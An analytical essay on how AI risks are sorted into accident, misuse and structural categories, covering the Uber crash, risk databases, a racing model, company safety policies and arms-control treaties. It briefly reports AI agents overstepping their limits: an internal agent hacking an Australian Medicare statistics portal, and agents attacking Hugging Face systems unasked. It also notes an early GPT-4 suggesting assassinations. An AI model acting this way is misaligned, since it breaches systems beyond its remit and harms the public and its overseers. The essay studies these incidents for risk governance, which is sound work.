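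Steven Byrnes argued that newcomers need the distinction. He had found that many people who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody must want this to happen, even after he repeatedly tells them otherwise. He also argued that an accident can be foreseeable. If a driver closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop, we say that he hit it accidentally, and we still blame him. Similarly, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and found plenty of fault.

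Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, agreed, noting that road safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests nobody is to blame. Usage varies, but Byrnes's version is closer to the technical definition from 2016, which defines an accident by what the designer wanted, not by what they could have foreseen.

Krueger's better argument is that accident and misuse aren't the only two possibilities, which doesn't depend on how people use the words. He added to his post that this was his main objection, and Byrnes accepted part of it. Two sides could fight a war with AI systems that do what their owners want, and humanity could die in the crossfire. Byrnes didn't think either side would necessarily be a bad actor. It would be odd to call such a war either an accident or misuse.

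### A legal scale of blame

Seb Farquhar suggested that Krueger was describing harm that is negligent but unintended, and so lies between accident and misuse. Lawyers already have words for this middle ground. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post proposed borrowing a scale with five levels, shown here with invented examples about a company whose delivery robots hit pedestrians:

| Level | What the person wanted or knew | Example |
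|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | A manager sends a robot to run somebody over. |
| Oblique intent | Knew that the harm would be a side effect | The company knows that faster robots will hit more people, and speeds them up anyway. |
| Recklessness | Knew that there was a chance of harm | The company suspects that the brakes are unreliable and keeps using them. |
| Negligence | Should have known that there was a chance | Nobody tests the robots in the rain. |
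| Accident | Couldn't have been expected to know | A part has a hidden flaw that no reasonable test would reveal. |

This improves on two categories, especially for a court, but it may be less useful inside a company. Rob Bensinger objected to a similar proposal because an engineer who hears about "recklessness risk" will probably think, "I don't feel reckless at work", and stop worrying.

The scale also grades one person's state of mind, while incentives can influence people at every level of it. Competition might explain both why the company sped up its robots and why nobody tested them in the rain. If every owner in the ten-factory example knew that a night shift would pollute the others, the harm was a known side effect for each of them, although none could have prevented much of it alone. Structural harm therefore needn't be blameless, which partly answers Shah. But the scale and the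 incentives vary independently, so "structural" doesn't belong on the same list as "negligent" or "intended", which is a fairly strong argument for treating structure as a perspective.

### Uber's crash in 2018

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their account of the Uber crash in February 2019, nine months before the official investigation ended. They reported that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed the car's vision. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

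The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), supports only part of this. The car detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path, so the commentators who blamed the car's vision were partly right. The software recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for Uber's system to avoid it, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking would only make the crash less severe.

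Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations run by Volvo, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. So Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right that a disabled brake mattered a great deal.

There is less evidence about motive. In its preliminary report, which KQED quoted, the NTSB said that the emergency braking was off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That fits the engineers' fear of an oversensitive car, but it isn't evidence that they were thinking about rivals. In the findings of its final report, the NTSB blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and mentioned neither competitors nor the chief executive.

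The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). In Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*, he describes the failures of both the car and its operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem". This is very close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about proximate causes. But Sumwalt traced the causes to one organization, as theorists of organizational accidents might, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced them further back, to the market.

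The single-agent test gives different results depending on which risk we mean:

- **This crash.** The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its impact if she had been watching the road. Uber could probably have prevented it too, by leaving Volvo's brakes on. Changing either one's behavior would have been enough, so the crash passes the test.
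- **Uber's testing program.** Replacing the operator might not have helped much, because distraction is what the board called "a typical effect of automation complacency", in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber itself could have done far more. It had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of how they behaved. If each of two operators looks away 10% of the time, independently of the other, nobody is watching only 1% of the time. The risk still passes the test, but only with the company as the agent.
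- **All testing on public roads.** Uber's reforms did nothing about other companies' cars. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests, and companies could choose whether to send the federal regulator a safety assessment. Here the risk probably fails the test.

The NTSB seems to have worried most about the last of these. Five of its six recommendations went to regulators or their association, and only one went to Uber.

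### The Medicare breach of 2026

An AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website early on June 19, 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), somebody had asked it to research medical spending, and it lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, it hacked into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

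The company's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public, and staff didn't notice the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during training and evaluation. By the usual definition this was an accident, because OpenAI didn't intend it. Its place on the legal scale is less clear. Letting an agent without safeguards reach real websites was reckless if OpenAI knew the agent might break into things, and may have been negligent if OpenAI didn't know.

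OpenAI could have greatly reduced the risk on its own, for example by keeping its agents away from live websites or by restoring the safeguards. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The portal's owner had much less control over the general risk. Repairing the portal would have protected that one site, but the agent had already moved on from another target. OpenAI named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

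This risk passes the single-agent test, at least for OpenAI's own agents. Anyone who wants to call it structural would have to show that competition led the company to run agents this way, perhaps by citing internal messages about deadlines. It isn't enough that OpenAI has rivals, because then every mistake by an AI company with rivals would be structural.

### A hurried security fix

Harm can occur without an obvious culprit. Suppose that researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in free software that runs millions of websites. They report it privately to the volunteers who maintain the software, who need two weeks to test a repair. After three days, news of the flaw leaks. Attackers can now use AI to look for it too, so the volunteers release a barely tested repair. The repair breaks some websites, and other owners take theirs offline to be safe.

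The AI did what the researchers wanted, nobody has attacked anything, and the volunteers and website owners are all acting sensibly. The obvious person to blame is whoever talked too soon. If very few people could have found the flaw, that person's silence would have given the volunteers their two weeks, and the case passes the single-agent test. It fails if dozens of teams are searching the same code with similar tools, because another team would probably have found the flaw soon anyway. Researchers could find out which is closer to the truth by counting how often separate teams report the same flaw within a few weeks of each other.

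### How coders sort risks and incidents

It is easy to choose a few cases that suit an argument. Large databases are less selective, but none of those below has a label for structural risk.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT database that began with Yampolskiy's table. The database contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, and the researchers had enough information to code 1,480 of them by cause. They coded 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as "other", and also recorded whether a person or an AI system was the cause. More than half of the risks fit neither the ordinary picture of misuse nor that of an accident. About 23% involve a person causing harm intentionally, the combination closest to misuse, and about 20% involve an AI system causing harm unintentionally, the combination closest to an accident.

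Slattery and colleagues labelled the rest "other" because the description didn't make the intention clear, or because the harm could happen either way. One of their examples is a warning that outside software tools "present trustworthiness and privacy issues", which could refer to a thief or to a bug. A large "other" share is evidence that people often describe risks without mentioning anyone's intentions. The label doesn't depend on whether competition is involved, so these risks aren't necessarily structural. The repository covers competition as a topic, alongside subjects such as environmental harm, and risks on that topic can involve either intended or unintended harm.

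The 35% figures are also less reliable than they look. A risk counts as intentional if it is an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal". Taken literally, that includes known side effects, such as pollution from a factory whose owner doesn't want to pollute. The Medicare breach could be coded as intentional or unintentional, since OpenAI didn't expect it but the agent was pursuing a goal when it broke in. A single person coded each risk, sometimes after discussion with the team, and Slattery and colleagues haven't formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. The figures also measure how often frameworks mention risks, not how often harm happens.

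Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, counted incidents instead. They used AI to search millions of news articles and grouped about 265,000 reports into 54,386 incidents. To check the labels, they had experts review 2,285 incidents, two experts for each. Agreement between the experts was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

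If two coders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.74 means they agreed on 87% of cases. That is good, but it measures agreement on the labels overall, not on intent alone. The experts were also correcting labels that a language model had suggested. Two people who see the same suggestion are more likely to agree, even if the suggestion is poor.

A model then labeled the whole collection. On the test cases, it matched the experts' label for intent 78% of the time. If it did equally well on the rest, the experts would disagree with its intent label for nearly 12,000 of the 54,386 incidents. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the labels for broad comparisons, not for judging single incidents. They add that an incident in a category such as "other" may belong to a pattern that the scheme doesn't capture well.

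The collection probably leaves out many structural harms. Zhang and colleagues kept a report only if it identified a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. Only about a third of the reports on AI risk met these conditions. The conditions are reasonable for matching reports of the same event, but an article about the gradual loss of privacy, or about pressure on companies to release products early, will rarely meet them. Such a database will mostly contain harms whose immediate cause is an identifiable person or machine, even if structural causes are common.

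### How to test whether coders can recognize structural risk

A better study would ask independent coders to use the structural label itself, without suggestions from a model. They might classify 200 descriptions of incidents and risks as accident, misuse or structural, and separately rate how much bad intentions, incompetence and incentives contributed to each. If they agreed on the categories, structure would be usable as a kind of risk, and it would make sense to report its share. If they agreed only on the ratings, it would work better as a perspective. If they agreed on neither, the term would be too vague for either purpose.

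The researchers would need to report agreement on the structural label separately, because overall agreement can be high even when coders often disagree about a rare label. Suppose two coders each call five of 100 cases structural, but only two of those cases are the same. They agree on 94 of the 100 cases, but kappa for the structural label is only about 0.37.

Another useful test would give different coders different accounts of the same event. Half could read Zwetsloot and Dafoe's version of the Uber crash, which mentions competitors and worried engineers, while the other half read the NTSB's findings about safety culture. If the first group called the crash structural and the second called it an accident, the label would depend more on what the writer chose to include than on the crash itself.

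Even if coders agreed closely on which risks are structural, that wouldn't prove the category is useful, since people can agree about a distinction that makes no practical difference. A stronger test would be to measure risks before and after a government changes the rules for a whole industry. If the risks coders had called structural fell much more than those they had called accidents, the label would have been useful to the government.

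## Which remedies each view supports, and whether one careful actor is enough

New industry-wide rules are only one way to reduce the danger from AI. People tend to favor remedies that fit the kind of risk they have in mind, and they also consult different experts. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in 2019 that people worried about misuse looked for lessons in biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can help or harm, while those worried about accidents turned to machine learning scientists and engineers.

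| View | Main remedies | Purpose | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Limits on access, review of research before publication, deterrence | Keep dangerous abilities from people who would abuse them, and punish those who do | Specialists in security and in other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology |
| Accident | Testing, robustness, interpretability, incident reporting | Find faults early, keep systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, understand how they reach decisions, and learn from failures | Machine learning scientists and engineers |
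| Structure | Liability, regulation, shared standards, treaties with verification | Make carelessness expensive, hold competitors to the same rules, and let them check on each other | Social scientists, historians and lawyers, with engineers to design the checks |

Some work helps with more than one kind of risk. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. A well-aligned chatbot makes fewer dangerous mistakes, and also refuses to help a user build a weapon if its developer wants it to refuse.

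But a system can also become more helpful and more dangerous at the same time. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only later trained it to refuse harmful requests. When a tester of the early version pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some of them. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release that version.

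A company can adopt most remedies for misuse and accidents on its own, at least for its own products. Whether that is enough depends on whether competition keeps the overall risk high no matter what one developer does.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far a race could erode safety in a very simple case. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the result depends on four things:

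- **Capability.** Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and *µ*. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- **Safety.** Each team chooses its precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
- **Enmity.** This number, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
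- **The number of teams,** *n*.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. Both teams will then choose a safety level of 0.5. If one of them cuts its precautions by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5 to it on average, so it gains about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less safe, which costs it the same 0.005. Neither team gains by changing course, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The general formula for teams that don't know anyone's capability is:

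chance of disaster = 1 − *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

(The chance is zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*.) With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the chance is zero, but with five teams it is still 60%.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If both teams in the first example know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that the teams were always safest when none of them knew anyone's capability, including their own.

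The paper covers only teams that all follow their own interests. But we can use the same setup to calculate what happens if one team takes full precautions regardless:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Every team follows its own interest | 50% | 80% |
| One team takes full precautions, and the others don't react | 44% | 80% |
| One team takes full precautions, and the others know this and adjust | 12% | 75% |

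With five teams, the careful one almost never wins, so its caution makes hardly any difference. With two teams, the rival can be much more careful once it knows the careful team will be slow. The careful team benefits too, since its chance of winning safely rises from 25% to 33%. But it would do even better by promising caution and secretly cutting corners, so its rival needs some way to check. In this model, one careful actor can therefore remove most of the risk if it has only one rival and that rival can trust it.

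These percentages come from invented inputs, and the model leaves out customers, courts and the chance to learn from smaller accidents. Later work also found that racing doesn't always call for stricter rules. In 2020 the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a race in which developers copy successful strategies. Developers who ignored safety tended to win if the race could be won soon, which left society worse off. If the prize was a long way off, society did better under some conditions when developers took more risk.

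### How safer technology can add to the danger

Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which an AI system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to be good for society. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion, while a disaster would cost the company $100 billion and everyone else $900 billion. At a 15% chance of disaster, the company's expected loss is $15 billion, which is more than it would earn, so it keeps the system in the laboratory. If its engineers then cut the chance to 8%, its expected loss falls to $8 billion and it releases the system, exposing the public to an expected loss of $72 billion. If we leave aside the benefits to customers, the release benefits society only if the chance of disaster is below 1%.

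Competition can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of a race between two teams, if a new technique makes disaster 20% less likely at any given level of precautions, the teams cut their precautions from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%. They cut precautions because winning is worth more when the winner's AI is more likely to work, and because each skipped precaution does less harm. The technique lowers the overall chance of disaster only if it cuts the danger at any given level of precautions by more than half.

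That is my-team-first reasoning taken to an extreme, and real engineers may not respond so coldly.

Research can also reduce how much precautions slow a team down, which has the opposite effect. If the same precautions slowed each team down only half as much, both teams in this example would take all of them. Guest and colleagues still thought alignment research well worth funding, but they wanted regulators to be able to block releases riskier than society is willing to accept.

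### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies address the problem of competition in their own safety policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

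That commitment always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

OpenAI adopted a similar exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

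Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the implied promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

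1. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could do the work of top research teams, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as the lead does.
2. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay if necessary.
3. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

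The first commitment resembles the race model, in which a leader who knows its rivals' capability takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

A policy's starting point matters as much as its conditions. Under the older policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival was careless. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs. Two companies with the older kind of policy stay careful until one of them becomes careless, whereas two with the newer kind can each wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards first, much like hunters who doubt that the rest will stay at their posts.

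Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that an honest policy was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also pointed out that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

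These clauses are good evidence that developers expect competition to limit what they can do, but weaker evidence that it does, since a company benefits from the belief that its rivals leave it no choice.

### Delays in 2026

Both companies have since held back despite the competition. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and that it paused some work and slowed the model's development. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level needs strong safeguards during development and before release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack.

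Monitoring alone, one of the new safeguards, had a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had reached the critical level and would need stronger protections. It has since made a newer version public, so it delayed the technology but did not give it up.

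On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It won't use a model that advances the state of the art for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training that model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on November 30, so investors don't seem to have expected the delays to hurt it much.

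They may have been right. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026):

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

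Lifland thought the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days because other research would continue in the meantime, though he suspected this was a slight underestimate. All these numbers are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the 14 days. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separated us from dangerous AI, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

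Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects one careful company to matter mainly through its effect on others, which he calls a "race to the top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the answer, but it describes how competition for staff could reward safety.

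The delays of 2026 are evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that it prevents developers from slowing down at all. They don't show how a company would behave if caution meant permanently losing the lead. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful after the Hugging Face incident, since another incident could have driven away customers and led to stricter laws.

### The missile treaty and the ozone agreement

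Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited two treaties as evidence that rivals can sometimes change the incentives they all face. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. A country that could shoot down most of its enemy's missiles might feel safe enough to strike first, and the enemy would build more missiles to get through. Each side agreed to defend no more than two sites, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one.

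Several things made the agreement possible. Only two countries had to sign it. The defenses were very expensive, and many experts doubted they would work, so neither side gave up much. The defenses also depended on huge radars that took years to build and were visible to satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar in Siberia, in a place where the treaty didn't allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation.

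The treaty let either side leave with six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. His government wanted defenses against missiles from countries outside the treaty, such as North Korea. An agreement between two rivals can lose its appeal when a third country acquires the same technology.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had to cover far more countries. It restricted ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Fairly few companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, publicly backed international limits in 1986. American producers already faced restrictions at home and preferred rules that would also bind their foreign competitors. Substitutes were also being developed.

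Negotiators also discouraged countries from staying out by having members restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Poorer members got extra time and, later, money to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Scientists can detect cheating by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

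AI has some of the features that helped limit missile defenses. The largest data centers are expensive, take a long time to build and are easy to see from above. But satellite images don't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or running a shopping website, and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it. AI also has no safer substitute that does the same job, which is what helped most in protecting the ozone layer.

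*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) puts coordination with China last in a three-step plan, after outside checks on companies and coordination within democracies. Lifland thinks coordination with China is probably essential, because making the most advanced AI safe may take many years and the American lead is much shorter. The American and Chinese governments have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far less than a treaty, but it might help them agree on what they are trying to prevent.

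### Are structural remedies too slow?

Critics can object that "change the incentives" is too vague to act on, and that anything specific will take years to negotiate, while a company can block dangerous requests or test a model this month. Amodei has described political institutions as very slow. If AI advances as fast as he expects, a treaty may arrive too late, and it makes sense to put most of the effort into restricting access and testing models now.

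The objection is right about priorities for the next few months, but structural remedies vary widely in speed. The talks on the missile treaty took about two and a half years, while the final negotiations on the Montreal Protocol took less than a year. Some proposals are also quite specific. A legislature could put Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period into law, and by Lifland's estimates it would achieve about four times as much as Anthropic's voluntary wait.

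Access and testing rules also depend on incentives. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the US government set up a program in 2026 to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their developers share them with other trusted partners. But the program is voluntary, so a company in a hurry can decline. Anthropic had supported state laws that require companies to publish their safety practices, but it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough and that governments needed to do more.

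We also know less about which rules "work now" than the objection assumes. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries on AI incidents and sorted the responses reported for 6,893 of them. Many of the responses were legal or regulatory actions, or restrictions on the system involved. But the researchers relied on news articles and didn't check whether anyone carried out the responses or whether they prevented further harm.

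Testing and structural remedies can work together. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses some of its work and tells other developers, who pause related work too. They all resume once adequate safeguards are in place. The test is an ordinary accident or misuse remedy, while the shared pause removes much of the competitive disadvantage of failing it. Companies might need government help to coordinate, because competition law can make it risky for rivals to agree to slow down.

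### Evaluators inside the companies

Some measures serve all three views. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its own employees, and it has since begun working with them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could help in three ways:

- **Misuse:** they can check that the promised barriers against hackers and weapon makers exist and work.
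- **Accidents:** they can examine how a company trains its models, as well as the finished product, and report incidents that it might prefer to keep quiet.
- **Structure:** they can confirm that a company is really slowing down when it says so, which gives its rivals less reason to fear that they are waiting alone.

In the race between two teams, this last kind of trust lowered the chance of disaster from 44% to 12%. It would help less in a race among five teams, unless most of them let evaluators in. Amodei wants governments to require every leading company to let them in. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to criticize it.

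Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that a race can become less dangerous when competitors learn about a rival's precautions, but more dangerous when they learn about its abilities. An evaluator could therefore report that a company had kept to its safeguards without revealing how close its next model is.

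## Who adopted the three categories and how later frameworks changed them

Within about four years of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article, a fairly small group of researchers, many of them in Oxford and Cambridge, had started to treat accidents, misuse and structural risk as a set, which made it possible to compare remedies for the three. Most later frameworks kept misuse but divided accidents in new ways, and few kept structural risk in its original sense.

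### The first users

Many newcomers learned about AI safety from an online course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. An effective altruism group in Cambridge ran the course, and one round in 2021 had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Students on the 2022 version, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, read Dafoe's 2020 essay in the last week. One suggested discussion question was "How worried are you about misuse vs structural vs accident risk?"

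Richard Ngo, who compiled the readings, told students that he didn't usually use the term "accident" risks, because "deliberate" misbehavior by an AI is quite different from a standard accident.

A companion course on AI governance opened in late 2021. AI governance is the study of how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help. The course's organizer wrote in *AI Governance Course* that the field still had no broad, thorough introduction that could take many students.

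In February 2022 a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk organized an introductory talk around accident, misuse and structure, and credited the categories to Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The speaker's example of structural risk was a "flash war", an idea from the military analyst Paul Scharre. Automated defenses on the border between North and South Korea might react to each other faster than people could follow, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash, and start a war that nobody had planned. The speaker also said that people generally sorted AI risk into these three groups, but Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that people often discussed only accidents and misuse.

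The categories also appeared in legal research. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed "accident, misuse, and structural risks" in his introduction and cited the 2016 paper on accidents, the 2018 report on malicious use and the Lawfare article. The rest of his paper is about Article 9 of the EU's draft AI Act and is organized around the law's purpose, scope, requirements and enforcement.

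Article 9 required companies that supply high-risk AI systems to look for risks that remained after they had met the Act's other requirements, and to reduce those risks to an acceptable level. A company can fix a faulty sensor or a weak password, but it can do little about the pressure on its competitors. A law that gives each company its own duties therefore addresses accidents and misuse better than structural risk.

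The draft Act sorted AI systems by how dangerous they were, not by the cause of the danger. It banned systems with unacceptable risks, set requirements for high-risk ones and left most others alone. Governments came closer to using parts of the split at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the summit's declaration named misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity among the risks of the most advanced AI. It also recognized broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, but none of these risks or effects clearly covers competition.

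*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, focuses on one of the three categories, accidents. Arnold and Toner agree that deliberate misuse deserves attention but give it only one paragraph. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an American missile-defense system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar, believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike.

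Arnold and Toner classify this scenario as a "robustness" failure, in which unfamiliar input makes a system malfunction. That explains why the interceptors took off, but the Chinese response depends on how much each side already fears the other, as with the false alarms in Schelling's work.

They did consider incentives, however. Competitive pressure comes first in their list of five conditions that make accidents more likely, and their example is the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with an Airbus plane. They in effect took a structural perspective on accidents without using the term. But none of their four recommendations, which include sharing accident reports and funding safety research, is mainly about reducing competition.

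### Why the categories spread

The influence of the courses is the best documented. When someone asked online where the term "structural" came from, another person replied that they had first seen it in the Lawfare article, which was a reading in the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. An older reading list for AI governance discussion groups opens with Dafoe's 2020 essay and nine pages of his 2018 agenda. Newcomers had few introductions to choose from, so a text that one or two courses assigned could reach a large share of them.

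Personal contact probably helped spread the categories too. Clarke and Whittlestone took many of their points from a talk by Zwetsloot, and thanked both Garfinkel and Dafoe. Schuett worked at the center that Dafoe had directed. But most of the teaching happened outside Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own institutions, since the main course came from Cambridge and Dafoe's center was in Oxford. Contact didn't always lead to adoption either, as Arnold and Toner, at the Georgetown center where Zwetsloot had worked, wrote only about accidents.

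There is also fairly good evidence that the Lawfare article filled a gap. On their center's website, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that analysts had done a good job on misuse and accidents, but that AI's effects on nuclear deterrence "do not fit neatly into this misuse-accident dichotomy". Schuett and the Cambridge speaker both used the article to fill this gap, matching accidents with the 2016 paper, misuse with the 2018 report and structure with the Lawfare article. The speaker had helped to write the 2018 report, which deliberately left system-level threats for others to cover.

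Brevity may have helped the three categories spread, but it can't be the whole explanation. Schuett could list all three in five words, but Garfinkel's 2018 list (instability, lock-in and accidents) was just as short and Martin Rees's "error and terror" was shorter, and neither became a standard way to introduce the subject.

Another suggestion is that the idea of structural risk gave political scientists a place in the field. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more historians and social scientists to work on AI, but there is little evidence that their article brought them in. A count of how many people with that training joined the field before and after 2019 would be hard to interpret because AI governance was growing quickly for other reasons.

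All this evidence comes from people who mentioned the categories. Anyone who read the article and didn't find it useful probably left no record.

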